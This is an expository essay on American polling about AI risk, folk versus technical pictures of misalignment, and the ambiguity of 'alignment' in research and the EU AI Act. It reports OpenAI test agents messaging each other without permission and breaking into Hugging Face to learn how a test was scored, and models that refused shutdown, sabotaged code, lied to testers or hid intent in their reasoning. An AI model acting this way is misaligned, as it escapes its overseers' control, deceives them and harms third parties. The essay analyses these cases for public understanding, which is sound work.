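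The first two rows come from the Sentience Institute, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the figure in the last row. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something that might happen, while Ipsos asked how likely it was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could be very concerned about it and still not call the risk high. This difference between the questions could explain the entire gap between 73 and 33 per cent, so the gap is not evidence of a change over time.

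Headlines about such polls tend to suggest stronger feelings than the answers do. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity, but people can believe this without being terrified. Quinnipiac found that only 38 per cent were "very concerned" about human survival.

None of the questions in the table specifies that AI would act on its own, and a government that used AI to design a weapon could also threaten human survival. The most common answer in the Ipsos poll is similarly ambiguous. 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but some respondents may have been thinking of criminals using AI, and others of AI agents breaking in without being told to.

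### How much of a mind people see in AI

In the popular picture of a machine revolt, the machine usually becomes aware of itself, comes to resent the people who made it or use it, and rebels. To believe this, people have to attribute a mind to AI, meaning thoughts, feelings or intentions of its own.

Most Americans don't seem to think current AI systems have much of a mind. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and asked whether they agreed with statements about generative AI, which produces text and images.

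| Generative AI systems ... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| can distinguish true from false | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| can distinguish right from wrong | 20% | 24% | 56% |

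The second statement matters most for misalignment. A system that can do only what people tell it might still follow a bad instruction, but it could not pursue a goal of its own. A quarter of respondents took no side on the statement, and a third rejected it. Only a fifth thought that AI could tell right from wrong, so a fair number of those who rejected the statement must believe that AI can depart from its instructions without moral understanding. Researchers who study misalignment believe much the same.

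At least 45 per cent of respondents wanted to hold AI systems responsible without agreeing that these systems can tell right from wrong. This is odd, because we don't usually blame even a person who lacks that ability. Many respondents may have meant that somebody should answer for the damage, but the questionnaire offered only the AI system. The statement about responsibility also refers to the system's "decisions", which makes the system sound like an agent before respondents have formed an opinion.

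Eom and colleagues also explained the technology before asking about it. They described generative AI as "a tool", which may have made people more likely to answer that it only follows orders. Earlier, when describing AI in general, they had said that some systems can do what they need to do without human supervision, which may have had the opposite effect.

People can also expect AI to cause unintended harm without imagining that it has a mind. In the same survey, 70 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences, a category that is far broader than misalignment and includes pollution and unemployment. Just 15 per cent agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, and more than half had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real.

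The metaphors people choose are similarly mixed. Comparisons to a tool and to a reasoning brain were equally common in *From tools to thieves*. A reasoning brain might turn on its owner in a way that a Swiss Army knife cannot, but many people who chose the brain may only have meant that AI is clever. The experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* separated autonomy, which means acting without direction, from sentience, which means having experiences such as pain. Films usually combine the two. Participants read about AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more to make them see a mind in the AI and give it moral consideration, while autonomy did more to make it seem threatening, so AI can frighten people without seeming to have feelings.

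Results from the Sentience Institute suggest that Americans regard machine sentience itself as something to prevent. In 2023, 70 per cent supported a global ban on developing it, while 63 per cent supported a ban on general AI that is smarter than humans. In technical accounts of misalignment, greater intelligence is the more obvious source of danger. Support for the sentience ban may reflect concern for AI welfare as well as fear, since 68 per cent also agreed that we must not cause language models unnecessary suffering if they become able to suffer.

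These percentages are probably too high. When the Sentience Institute asked people whether they supported regulation that slows AI development, 71 per cent said yes, and when it asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37 per cent said yes. The two figures add up to 108 per cent, which suggests that some people agree with whichever statement they read.

### The folk picture and the technical picture

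The best-known films about AI are closer to the research literature than their reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills members of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it, and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. Neither plot depends on the machine hating anyone. Resentment plays a larger part in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", in which artificial workers rise up against the people who exploit them.

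| | Folk picture | Technical picture |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the problem | The machine becomes aware of itself | Training produces a goal that the developers didn't intend |
| Consciousness | Essential | Makes no difference |
| Attitude to people | Resentment or hatred | Need not have one |
| When it starts | After a period of loyal service | During training, perhaps long before anyone notices |
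| What people see | Open revolt | Often what looks like good work |
| Size of the harm | The end of humanity | Anything from a faked test result to a takeover |
| Remedy | Destroy the machine or switch it off | Correct the training, supervise the system and limit its access |

Consciousness is the easiest difference to explain. A chess program can trap a player's queen without experiencing anything, because it only has to reliably find moves that lead to a win. Researchers disagree about whether AI could be conscious, but they can study whether a coding model tampers with its tests without settling that question.

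An AI also would not need malice to come into conflict with people. Soares and Fallenstein expected conflict because people use resources that a very capable system could use for almost any goal. Similarly, a builder who drains a pond harms the frogs without having anything against them. If this view is right, being polite to such a system would not protect people.

The pictures also differ in how the trouble starts. Skynet serves the military until it becomes self-aware, and then it becomes an enemy. The program in Hubinger and colleagues' maze does not change in this way. If it learned the wrong rule, it did so while its behaviour was perfect. When the programmers changed the maze, it kept following that rule, so an observer might wrongly say that it had turned against its instructions.

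Films and researchers both describe AI that resists being switched off. In the films, the machine wants to live. Researchers argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is turned off. Someone who learned about this danger from *Terminator* would predict the same behaviour as researchers but explain it differently.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

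The two pictures can be compared with a real incident from July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, an attacker broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The company announced the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July that the attacker was probably a swarm of its own agents. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could attack computer systems, and had meant to keep them isolated from the outside world and from each other.

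METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, independently investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its results on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

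This is misalignment in the narrow sense, because OpenAI wanted to measure a skill inside a closed test and nobody there asked the agents to break into another company. The case also meets DeepMind's requirement of harm. If METR is right about the motive, it resembles Gabriel's boat race, since the agents pursued the score rather than the skill it was meant to measure.

The case is less clear under Christiano's definition, which depends on whether the agents were trying to do what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had told them to attack computers, and an agent that mistook the outside company for part of the test would have misunderstood its instructions. Christiano would count that as a lack of competence. METR's finding about the motive doesn't rule this out, since an agent could be interested in the scoring and also be wrong about where the test ended. There were hundreds of agents, and the explanation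 may differ from one to another.

The break-in was not incompetence in the ordinary sense, because the agents succeeded at something difficult. It was not misuse either, because no person wanted it. Someone at Hugging Face could still reasonably accuse OpenAI of negligence, whatever the agents' goal was, because the company chose to train and test software for attacking computers and then failed to contain it.

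In the broad sense, the agents were clearly misaligned with Hugging Face because they damaged its interests. Whether they failed the standard of social judiciousness depends on whether such break-ins become a trend. Researchers concerned with takeover avoidance also have reason to be interested, because hundreds of agents cooperated in a way their developer had not allowed, even though they didn't seize lasting control of anything.

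Of the three parts of the popular picture, only rebellion has some support, because the agents left the space assigned to them and worked together against the rules. METR's account of their motive doesn't suggest resentment or depend on whether the agents were aware of anything. Their behavior resembles that of a pupil who breaks into the school office to find out how the teacher marks essays. This isn't an uprising, but it still calls for better security.

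### How the press described it

News reports often described AI agents as if they were rebelling. *Fortune* wrote in August of a "rogue AI attack on Hugging Face", and in September, after another incident, that OpenAI's agents had "escaped a secure 'sandbox' again". (A sandbox is a closed environment for testing software.) AFP, the French news agency, reported that nearly 700 agents had "coordinated" the attack. The Quinnipiac release begins with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and the Associated Press story in the *Los Angeles Times* calls the danger of models evading human control "once the stuff of science fiction".

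These words differ in how much they add to the facts. "Coordinated" agrees with METR's findings. "Rogue" is a fair word for something that acts outside its orders, and it is short enough for a headline, but people also use it for violent elephants and corrupt policemen, so it suggests a bad character. "Escaped" implies that the agents wanted to be free. Readers who saw only the headlines would learn that the agents had broken out and attacked a company, but not that they were apparently interested in how a test was scored.

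"Misaligned" would have been more accurate, but most readers would have learned less from it. A headline writer could have used ordinary words, such as "AI agents attack company to find out how test is marked". That story is also stranger than a revolt, and it would have helped readers understand the technical side.

### Whether opinions moved

The repeated poll questions don't show that the July incident frightened people. Only Quinnipiac's was asked shortly before and after July. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac calls little changed.

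The larger increase came before the March poll. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the March figure was up from 44 per cent in the previous year's poll. People became more pessimistic over that period without feeling better informed. The share who felt that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI fell slightly, from 47 to 45 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

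For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years fell from 41.9 to 39.5 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The last interviews took place on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, so the figures are a useful baseline from before the public could have known of the agents' role.

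One answer in the Annenberg survey did change a great deal in those four months, with opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rising from 49 to 61 per cent. If the centre had repeated that question only in September, the rise might have looked like an effect of the break-in.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. The second reading came after the incident, but the rise could have happened at any time in the nearly two years between readings. People may also have been angry about jobs, data centres or AI companies.

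None of these surveys included a question about AI acting on its own both before and after July. The Quinnipiac question about daily life is a poor substitute, because a person could become much more afraid of rogue agents and still expect AI to help with her letters. Even a change in answers to a question about AI acting on its own would be hard to attribute to the break-in, because by late September the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, President Trump had resisted one, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. The order of people's worries was consistent across the polls. In the Anthropic survey of late 2025, Americans named misuse more often than AI going rogue, and in September 2026 they were still more worried about people than about AI acting on its own.

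### Wrong about the mechanism, right about the danger?

A defender of the popular view could reply that why an AI misbehaves is a detail. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents resented the company or were curious about a score. On this argument, people who expect machines to slip out of control, deceive their operators and resist being switched off have understood what matters, and correcting them about consciousness is pedantry. Soares and Fallenstein predicted the same kinds of behaviour from a machine without malice.

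In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. An engineer who worries about proxy goals and a voter who worries about Skynet can both support that policy without first convincing each other.

The public and researchers would disagree once somebody had to write standards for inspecting AI. Inspectors guided by the folk picture would look for signs of awareness or hostility. A model that cheats on its tests may show neither and be friendly and helpful in every conversation. These inspectors might also be alarmed by a chatbot that writes an angry speech about its captivity only because a user asked for one. Inspectors guided by the technical picture would focus on how developers reward a system and what it does when it can get the reward without doing the work.

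The popular belief that a machine must become conscious before it is dangerous also makes it easy to reassure people for bad reasons. Anyone who holds this belief and thinks today's AI has no inner life can stop worrying, but the agents that carried out the July break-in may well have had none. If they felt nothing, a ban on machine sentience, which 70 per cent supported in 2023, would not have prevented the break-in. People who blame the machine may also pay less attention to the company that chose the test, the scoring and the security measures.

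The folk picture is also only partly right about the danger. In the films, AI threatens to end humanity, and experts disagree about how likely that is. The break-in is evidence that present agents can act together outside the limits set for them and do real damage. It is much weaker evidence that later systems will take over the world, which would require far greater abilities and a goal that people could not correct in time. Many Americans seem to make a similar distinction. In the Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI will hack secure systems, and fewer than half as many saw a high risk of extinction.

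## Does loose use of the word do harm?

Inspectors who expect a dangerous machine to be hostile may pass a friendly one that cheats on its tests. Some researchers think the word "alignment" leads people into similar mistakes, because speakers use it for such different things. The case against loose use has four steps:

1. "Alignment" names several different properties.
2. Listeners often can't tell which property a speaker means.
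3. They therefore draw false conclusions about AI systems.
4. Those conclusions change decisions, such as what people buy, fund or regulate.

Harm from loose use of "aligned" can be rare even if readers sometimes misunderstand the word and act on the mistake. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people read that a new chatbot is "aligned", 400 of them can't tell what the word means, 200 of those guess wrong, and 20 make a mistaken decision based on the wrong guess. They would do little damage by choosing the wrong chatbot for recipes, but one of them might be buying software for a hospital. Some of the 20 would have made the same decision after reading "safe" or "reliable", so the word "aligned" didn't cause those decisions.

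### Can listeners tell what is meant?

There is good evidence that people use the word for several different properties. A system can do its task as its developers want and still make society worse, and a system that does its task badly and makes society worse can still pose no danger of seizing control. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes research communities that often share terms but differ in motivation and scope. It treats alignment as one of several kinds of work within AI safety. Alignment concerns a system's objectives, while control means constraining harmful behaviour and interpretability means examining how a model works inside. A system with the wrong objectives could therefore be safe for a time because its operators constrain what it can do.

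It is less clear that listeners get confused. Many words have several meanings and cause no confusion. Someone who hears that a man was fishing from the bank knows that it was a riverbank. "Alignment" is a harder case because its meanings are related, which linguists call polysemy, and two of them can fit the same sentence. "This feed isn't aligned with its users" could mean that the feed doesn't follow their instructions or that it makes them sleep less.

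Specialists mix up the meanings too. Jha and colleagues wrote their paper to separate the uses of the word, yet they first describe task reliability as carrying out the tasks users give a system, and later as matching its developers' intentions. Users and developers can want different things, as the girl and the owner of the video app do. The paper's definition of misalignment for takeover avoidance, read literally, also covers an addictive feed, though the surrounding discussion is plainly about machines that might overpower us.

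These examples of unclear writing by careful writers make it plausible that other people get confused, but they don't show how often that happens. A simple test would be to give people a news item that calls an AI system aligned and ask them what they think the system does, but no study seems to have done this. Field found that a third of AI professionals had at most heard of the alignment problem. This shows unfamiliarity rather than confusion, since someone who has never seen a word may ask what it means.

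### "Aligned" heard as "good for society"

An invented example shows how the first kind of mistake might happen. A head teacher is choosing a mathematics tutor for her pupils, and a salesman tells her that his company's new chatbot is its "best-aligned model yet". The company's engineers used the phrase to mean that the chatbot follows the company's instructions more reliably than earlier models did. The company has instructed it to keep pupils coming back every day, and it does this by giving away answers whenever they get frustrated. Although nobody has lied to her, the head teacher takes the phrase to mean that the tutor is good for children.

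Developers may make the same mistake about their own products. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws on system safety engineering, which aims to prevent accidents in complex machinery. That discipline distinguishes between whether a system meets its requirements, which describe what people want it to do, and whether it causes harm. A crane can lift the load its buyer specified and still topple onto a passer-by because the buyer forgot to mention the soft ground. On this view, alignment with human values or intentions is only a requirement, and developers who equate it with safety can declare a system safe because it does what they intended.

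*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* goes further, claiming that this confusion has already let AI builders "abdicate safety". That would be a real harm, but the paper's argument for it rests on a comparison of definitions. A case in which a company skipped a safety check because its model counted as aligned would be much better evidence. The paper's more modest claim seems sound. Engineers developed their methods for finding hazards with the difference between requirements and safety in mind, so a team that blurs the difference may use those methods badly.

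Being aligned with a developer certainly doesn't make a system good for society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Ball and Hackemann (2026), who argue that alignment methods can also serve censorship and manipulation. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's wishes will work whether the developer is a charity or a censor. The paper also cites an argument that individually safe AI systems can still undermine institutions when millions of people use them. For example, one applicant with a well-written cover letter harms nobody, but once every applicant has one, employers can't learn anything from cover letters.

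Distrust of the speaker may protect many people from this mistake. Anthropic's survey found very little trust in AI companies, so a salesman who called his product aligned would not easily convince most Americans, whatever they thought the word meant.

### "Misaligned" heard as "hostile"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is hostile to people because it missed its target. *Gone Rogue?*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, discusses the reaction to reports by the research groups Apollo and Palisade on advanced models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests, the models had refused to shut down, sabotaged code and lied to testers, and headline writers speculated that AI was escaping human control. Forrester attributed the behaviour to flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions, and called it misalignment without malevolence.

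People drew too strong a conclusion from test results here, but the word "misaligned" doesn't seem to be the cause. Refusing to shut down sounds like rebellion however one describes it. Forrester used "misaligned" as a milder alternative to "rogue" to calm its readers. That may have reassured some readers, but perhaps not those who already connect "misaligned" with killer robots.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, treats misalignment as a matter of degree. In the more worrying cases, a model exploits a loophole, hides information or breaks one instruction to satisfy another because this advances an objective it was given or has learned. The most extreme case would be a model with a lasting objective that is incompatible with human safety or control. CSIS reports that studies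 have not shown such objectives in any deployed frontier model, though they have shown the kinds of harmful actions that people associate with that risk. If METR was right about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, those agents belong with the models that exploit loopholes. Someone who takes "misaligned" to mean "hostile" is assuming the most extreme case.

People can also take the word too lightly. Someone who knows it only from complaints about unhelpful chatbots may think that a misaligned superintelligence is one that gives bad advice, and wonder why anyone worries about it. This mistake has attracted less comment than that of picturing killer robots, but it could matter just as much to a politician who has to decide how seriously to take a warning.

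### A pollster's heading

Two published documents provide firmer evidence on this question. One is the 2025 Civiqs report, whose open answers supplied much of the earlier evidence about public complaints. Its last set of results, headed "AI Alignment", covers whether respondents think AI technology is generally a good or a bad thing and whether they think it is having a positive or negative impact on the world.

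| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither, or no impact | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technology is a good or bad thing | 35% | 44% | 12% | 9% |
| AI has a positive or negative impact on the world | 18% | 49% | 3% | 30% |

Neither question is about whether AI does what anyone intended. A woman who thinks that AI does exactly what its owners want, and that they want to replace her, would choose the unfavourable answer both times. Civiqs says the questions address whether people feel AI is aligned with what they want it to do, which is a broad use of the word. Elsewhere in the report, Civiqs uses the word in something close to the narrow sense, describing an autonomous AI turning on humanity as the worst outcome of "a failure of AI alignment".

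A journalist who read only the heading and the figures could write that half of Americans consider AI misaligned. This would be a fair summary in the broad sense of the word but false in the narrow sense, since few of the people who named a danger in the same study put runaway machines first.

Treating the heading as a measure of alignment also gives odd results. Between April and August 2025, the gap between favourable and unfavourable answers widened from 3 to 9 points on the first question and from 23 to 31 on the second. By this measure, AI became less aligned in four months, even if no model had changed. Among people who used AI daily in their private lives, 72 per cent called it a good thing, compared with 22 per cent of those who didn't use it privately at all. If using AI makes people like it, a company could raise "alignment" by recruiting more users, though Civiqs notes that polling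 can't establish whether use has this effect. Civiqs also has a commercial reason to prefer the broad sense, because it sells the tracking of public attitudes that it presents as critical to alignment.

Even so, the double meaning did no visible harm within the report. In its conclusion, Civiqs recommends fewer basic errors, stronger safeguards against malicious use, internal controls against bias and autonomous AI, outside regulation, and efforts to make people less dependent on AI. A writer who had confused the two meanings would probably not have separated these remedies. The report also prints the exact questions next to the results, so a careful reader can see what the pollster measured. The heading shows that people publish the word in two senses at once, but it is only conjecture that this gave anyone a false belief.

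### The wording of the EU's AI Act

The other document is the European Union's AI Act, which Jha and colleagues use as their main example of why the confusion matters to policymakers. They quote its references to "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". On their reading, the Act's treatment of auditing does not distinguish between the three ideals, so officials have no principled way to choose between very different tests. For example, an auditor looking for demographic bias might compare a model's answers about men and women, while one looking for dangerous autonomy might check whether the model can copy itself to another computer.

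According to Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the law's articles, international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same sentence separately lists the risk of models "self-replicating" and the ways models can cause harmful bias and discrimination. So the lawmakers distinguished between bias and dangerous autonomy, and they connected alignment with control. They didn't say whether "human intent" means the developer's, the user's or the public's.

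The other phrase comes from Article 51(1), which covers how to decide whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Models with these capabilities face extra duties, so the phrase is about choosing which models to regulate more strictly, not about auditing them for alignment.

The duty to test is in Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. It requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods and to try to make them misbehave, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The criticism is fair here, because the article doesn't divide the tests by kind of risk. But the article doesn't call for an audit of "alignment" either. A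 company has to work out what the systemic risks are, and the word "alignment" doesn't make that harder.

The Act does use "alignment" in two senses, which Jha and colleagues don't mention. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the documents that developers must supply, among them a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" where applicable. Alignment here is a step in making a model. In the recital, it is a relation between a finished model and what people want, which a company can fail to achieve even after carrying out the step.

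An official code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, supplied much of the missing detail in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate items among the model tendencies that can lead to systemic risk. It has other entries for hallucination, discriminatory bias, lack of reliable performance, and power-seeking. Some of these overlap, since the code's example of conflict with human values is disregard for fundamental rights, and discrimination is a case of that. Because lack of reliable performance has its own entry, simple incompetence does not count as misalignment in the code, though it would under the ideal of task reliability.

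Signatories to the code also agree to use evaluation teams with relevant knowledge of the particular risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Discrimination isn't one of the four, so developers examine it only as one of these further risks. The drafters openly gave loss of control priority over discrimination, and there is no sign that a confusing word led them to do so, though some people will think the priority wrong.

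The Act therefore illustrates unclear language in law, but it doesn't show that such language has led to a bad decision. Jha and colleagues say that officials "may be misled" about what to evaluate, but nobody has yet pointed to an auditor who ran the wrong test. The code also makes that mistake less likely for companies that sign it.

### When work on one ideal sets back another

Jha and colleagues argue that a change can serve one ideal of alignment while setting back another. If they are right, confusing the two can do harm, because a donor who wants one kind of alignment could pay for work that sets it back.

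| Change to an AI system | Serves | May set back |
|---|---|---|
| A language model makes up fewer facts | Task reliability and social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |
| A model gets better at mathematics but makes up more facts | Task reliability, for mathematics | Social judiciousness |
| A feed wins more clicks | Task reliability | Social judiciousness |
| A model learns to keep troubling passages out of its written reasoning | Task reliability | Takeover avoidance |
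| A chatbot contradicts its users' false beliefs more often | Social judiciousness | Takeover avoidance |

The first row is the least obvious. Someone worried about misinformation wants a model to stop inventing facts. A model that invents fewer facts is more competent and may better understand its own situation, including whether it is being tested. If it had harmful objectives, it could use that knowledge to deceive its supervisors, or deliberately do badly on a test so that they underestimate it. Someone worried about takeover may therefore want fewer hallucinations only alongside other safeguards.

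The written reasoning in the fourth row is the text that many models produce before they answer. Developers can train a model to keep this text inoffensive, but Jha and colleagues cite 2025 work by OpenAI suggesting that the model may then learn to hide its intent while the undesirable behaviour continues. Supervisors would then learn less about the model from reading its reasoning.

The last row involves flattery. Developers may give a chatbot better access to established facts and train it to push back, so that it stops agreeing with a man who believes he has overturned physics. That could help people like him, but it could also make the model more aware of its situation, and it gives the company more power to overrule users' beliefs. Researchers who fear that people will gradually lose influence to AI could reasonably object.

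Conflicts can arise even within one ideal, such as fairness. Facial recognition programs from IBM and other companies once recognized darker-skinned faces less accurately, partly because the training data contained too few of them. IBM had also tested such software with the New York police. Better data would make these programs fairer as software, but people who fear that the police will use them unjustly against darker-skinned residents might not welcome more reliable recognition. Jha and colleagues conclude that researchers should say whether they are worried about bad data or bad uses.

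They also give a general reason to expect conflicts. Asking a system to do only what we want is equivalent, in formal logic, to asking it to avoid whatever we don't want, but testers check the two differently. They can see whether a model solves 200 mathematics problems, but they can't list every way it might go wrong elsewhere. Developers who measure only what they want can therefore improve a model's test scores while it gets worse in ways they don't measure. For instance, OpenAI's own figures showed that o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, made up more facts about people than GPT-4.5 did.

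That comparison is one of the few measured results in the argument. The claim about hallucination and takeover is a conjecture, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how often reducing hallucinations also improves the abilities a scheming model would need. They tell critics who want data that researchers must separate the concepts before they can count anything. This is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the problem unknown.

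The conflicts would exist even if everyone spoke clearly. The word does harm only when it hides a conflict from someone who has to choose. For example, a foundation that fears an AI takeover might give a million euros to "alignment research", and the money might go to a team that reduces hallucinations. The foundation may then be paying for work it considers useless or even dangerous. A more specific word in the call for applications might prevent this. Something like this has probably happened, but Jha and colleagues don't document a case.

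### Do the ideals mostly converge?

Critics can reply that conflicts are possible but rare. A model that follows instructions, tells the truth and accepts correction seems better by every standard. Jha and colleagues agree that some work serves several ideals. Removing harmful material from training data can help prevent both social harm and takeover, with little loss of ability. Outside evaluations can also catch a model that works against people, a hidden fault planted by a dishonest developer, or a product too unreliable to release.

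They reply that outside evaluators must still choose what to test. Evaluators with limited time might test whether a model can replicate itself when the public is more concerned about discrimination, or the other way round. They have found no published argument that the ideals broadly support each other, and think anyone who believes this should provide one.

But the same demand applies to Jha and colleagues, because a handful of possible conflicts doesn't show that conflicts are common. Neither side has counted how often they occur. Jha and colleagues also overstate their case when they compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at the same time. A higher dose of a medicine may work better and cause worse side effects, yet an effective medicine without side effects is conceivable. In the same way, a system could be reliable at its tasks, good for society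 and no threat to human control. The examples show that ways of improving a system can compete, and clear language is useful for discussing this, but they don't show that the goals exclude each other.

### The case for the broad sense

Some people would reject the whole complaint and say that the public uses the word correctly. "Alignment" was an ordinary English word long before researchers borrowed it, and researchers haven't kept to one meaning. Soares and Fallenstein's original standard was human interests. By that standard, an engineer who calls a video feed aligned because it does what the company wants is using the word more loosely than a father who calls it misaligned because it harms his children.

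The broad sense is also useful because it gives people a word for the important question of who decides what AI systems aim at. Most of the people who live with the results had no say. Jha and colleagues mention the worry that large companies instil values in language models from above when a more democratic process could choose them. The clerks in the insurance company could make the same complaint. Their problem is about power and whether anyone had the right to decide for them. Scholars who speak of "thick alignment" want such questions to remain part of the discussion.

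A narrow definition can exclude those questions. Suppose that governments, universities and companies agree that the alignment problem is to make AI do what its developers intend. Engineers will then staff the alignment teams, research money will go to methods for controlling models, and a company may eventually announce that it has solved the alignment problem. The announcement could be true even if the feed still kept the girl awake, and the word "problem" would suggest that harms like hers were never part of what needed solving. The charge that builders equate their own intentions with safety supports this defence, because nobody could call a product aligned in the broad sense without first asking how it affects other people.

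This is a strong case for continuing to ask the question, but a weaker one for using the same word for it as for a technical fault. Anyone who wants to hold the owner of the video app responsible needs to be able to say that the feed did what he wanted. Calling the feed misaligned without explanation suggests a malfunction, which lets him promise that his engineers are working on it. The narrow sense is useful to his critics because it separates his choices from his engineers' mistakes. The father can keep the word, but his complaint is more effective if he says whom the feed is misaligned with.

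### Choosing clearer words

To avoid the confusion, people can qualify the term, use a different word, or state what is aligned with what. These remedies give quite different results when we apply them to claims from earlier sections.

| Loose claim | Qualified term | Different word | What is aligned with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video feed is misaligned. | The feed lacks thick alignment. | The feed is harmful. | The feed does what its owner wants and costs the girl her sleep. |
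| OpenAI's agents were misaligned. | The agents lacked intent alignment. | The agents were out of control. | The agents attacked a company that OpenAI had not meant them to attack. |
| Americans find AI misaligned. | Americans find AI socially misaligned. | Americans disapprove of AI. | About half of Americans think AI has a negative impact on the world. |

Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers use qualified terms. For example, people who use today's models to study takeover could call a model "preference-aligned" if it has states that resemble preferences and those preferences are desirable by some stated standard. A sceptic could then doubt that the model has preferences without having to argue about superintelligence. This would help specialists, but researchers already write about collective, socioaffective, decolonial and bidirectional alignment, and such terms don't help a head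 teacher who is told that a tutor is socioaffectively aligned. People can also claim too much by using a precise term. Saying that the agents lacked intent alignment is a claim about what they were trying to do, which the evidence leaves partly open.

Replacing "misalignment" with another word helps only if the new word is specific. The EU code's entries for discriminatory bias, hallucination and power-seeking are much more informative than "misalignment". The polls showed that a general word like "control" can mean a law, a switch or a sense of knowing what is real, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* criticizes the multitude of definitions that "safety" has within AI.

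Stating what is aligned with what takes more words and often means dropping the word "alignment". Jha and colleagues ask researchers to do this in their papers, and to explain the differences to policymakers and the public. Being this specific seems the best of the three remedies for general readers, because it identifies the principal and commits the speaker to a claim that somebody could check. Speakers can still be evasive by saying "Our model is aligned with human values", which has the right form, without saying which humans. The head teacher would learn more by asking the salesman what the company rewards the tutor for, and what happens when a pupil would be better off closing the app.

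Jha and colleagues would also like conferences to sort alignment papers into separate tracks, with reviewers who know the ideal in question. This might produce fairer reviews, but it might also deepen the division that Roytburg and Miller found between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller want to bring the two literatures together. Jha and colleagues consider this premature while it is unclear how far the aims of the two literatures conflict.

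## What helps people understand a technical term

A more specific sentence about an AI system should be easier to understand than the bare word "misaligned", but only a test on readers can show whether it is. A reader understands the narrow sense of the term if she can tell whether a new case counts. A coding model that rewrites its own tests counts, but a chatbot that writes fake bank letters for a fraudster doesn't. Understanding the term is separate from how someone feels about AI. For example, a man who pictures Skynet may be very worried and still sort the cases badly.

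No published study seems to have tested explanations of "misaligned" on the public. The closest evidence comes from climate science, experiments on jargon, and a large American study of messages about AI bias.

### Words that people think they know

People usually notice when they don't know a word, as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out in WAMC's *The Dangers Of Hidden Jargon In Communicating Science* (2017), an essay for American public radio. If a scientist told her grandfather that she worked on "broadband asymmetric acoustic transmission", he would ask what that was. He probably wouldn't ask about a "significant" result, because he uses the word himself. But a result can be statistically significant, meaning that it would be unlikely if there were no real effect, and still be too small to matter or of no interest, such as a finding that five-year-olds are significantly taller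 than snails are long.

Lombrozo calls such words hidden jargon. She writes, "The expert thinks she has been clear; the recipient thinks he has understood." Neither has a reason to check. The problem is worse when the expert doesn't know she is using a word in a special way. To an experimenter, one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second. In everyday speech, "cause" can also carry blame, as when people say the drunk driver caused the accident and don't mention the sober driver who could have prevented it.

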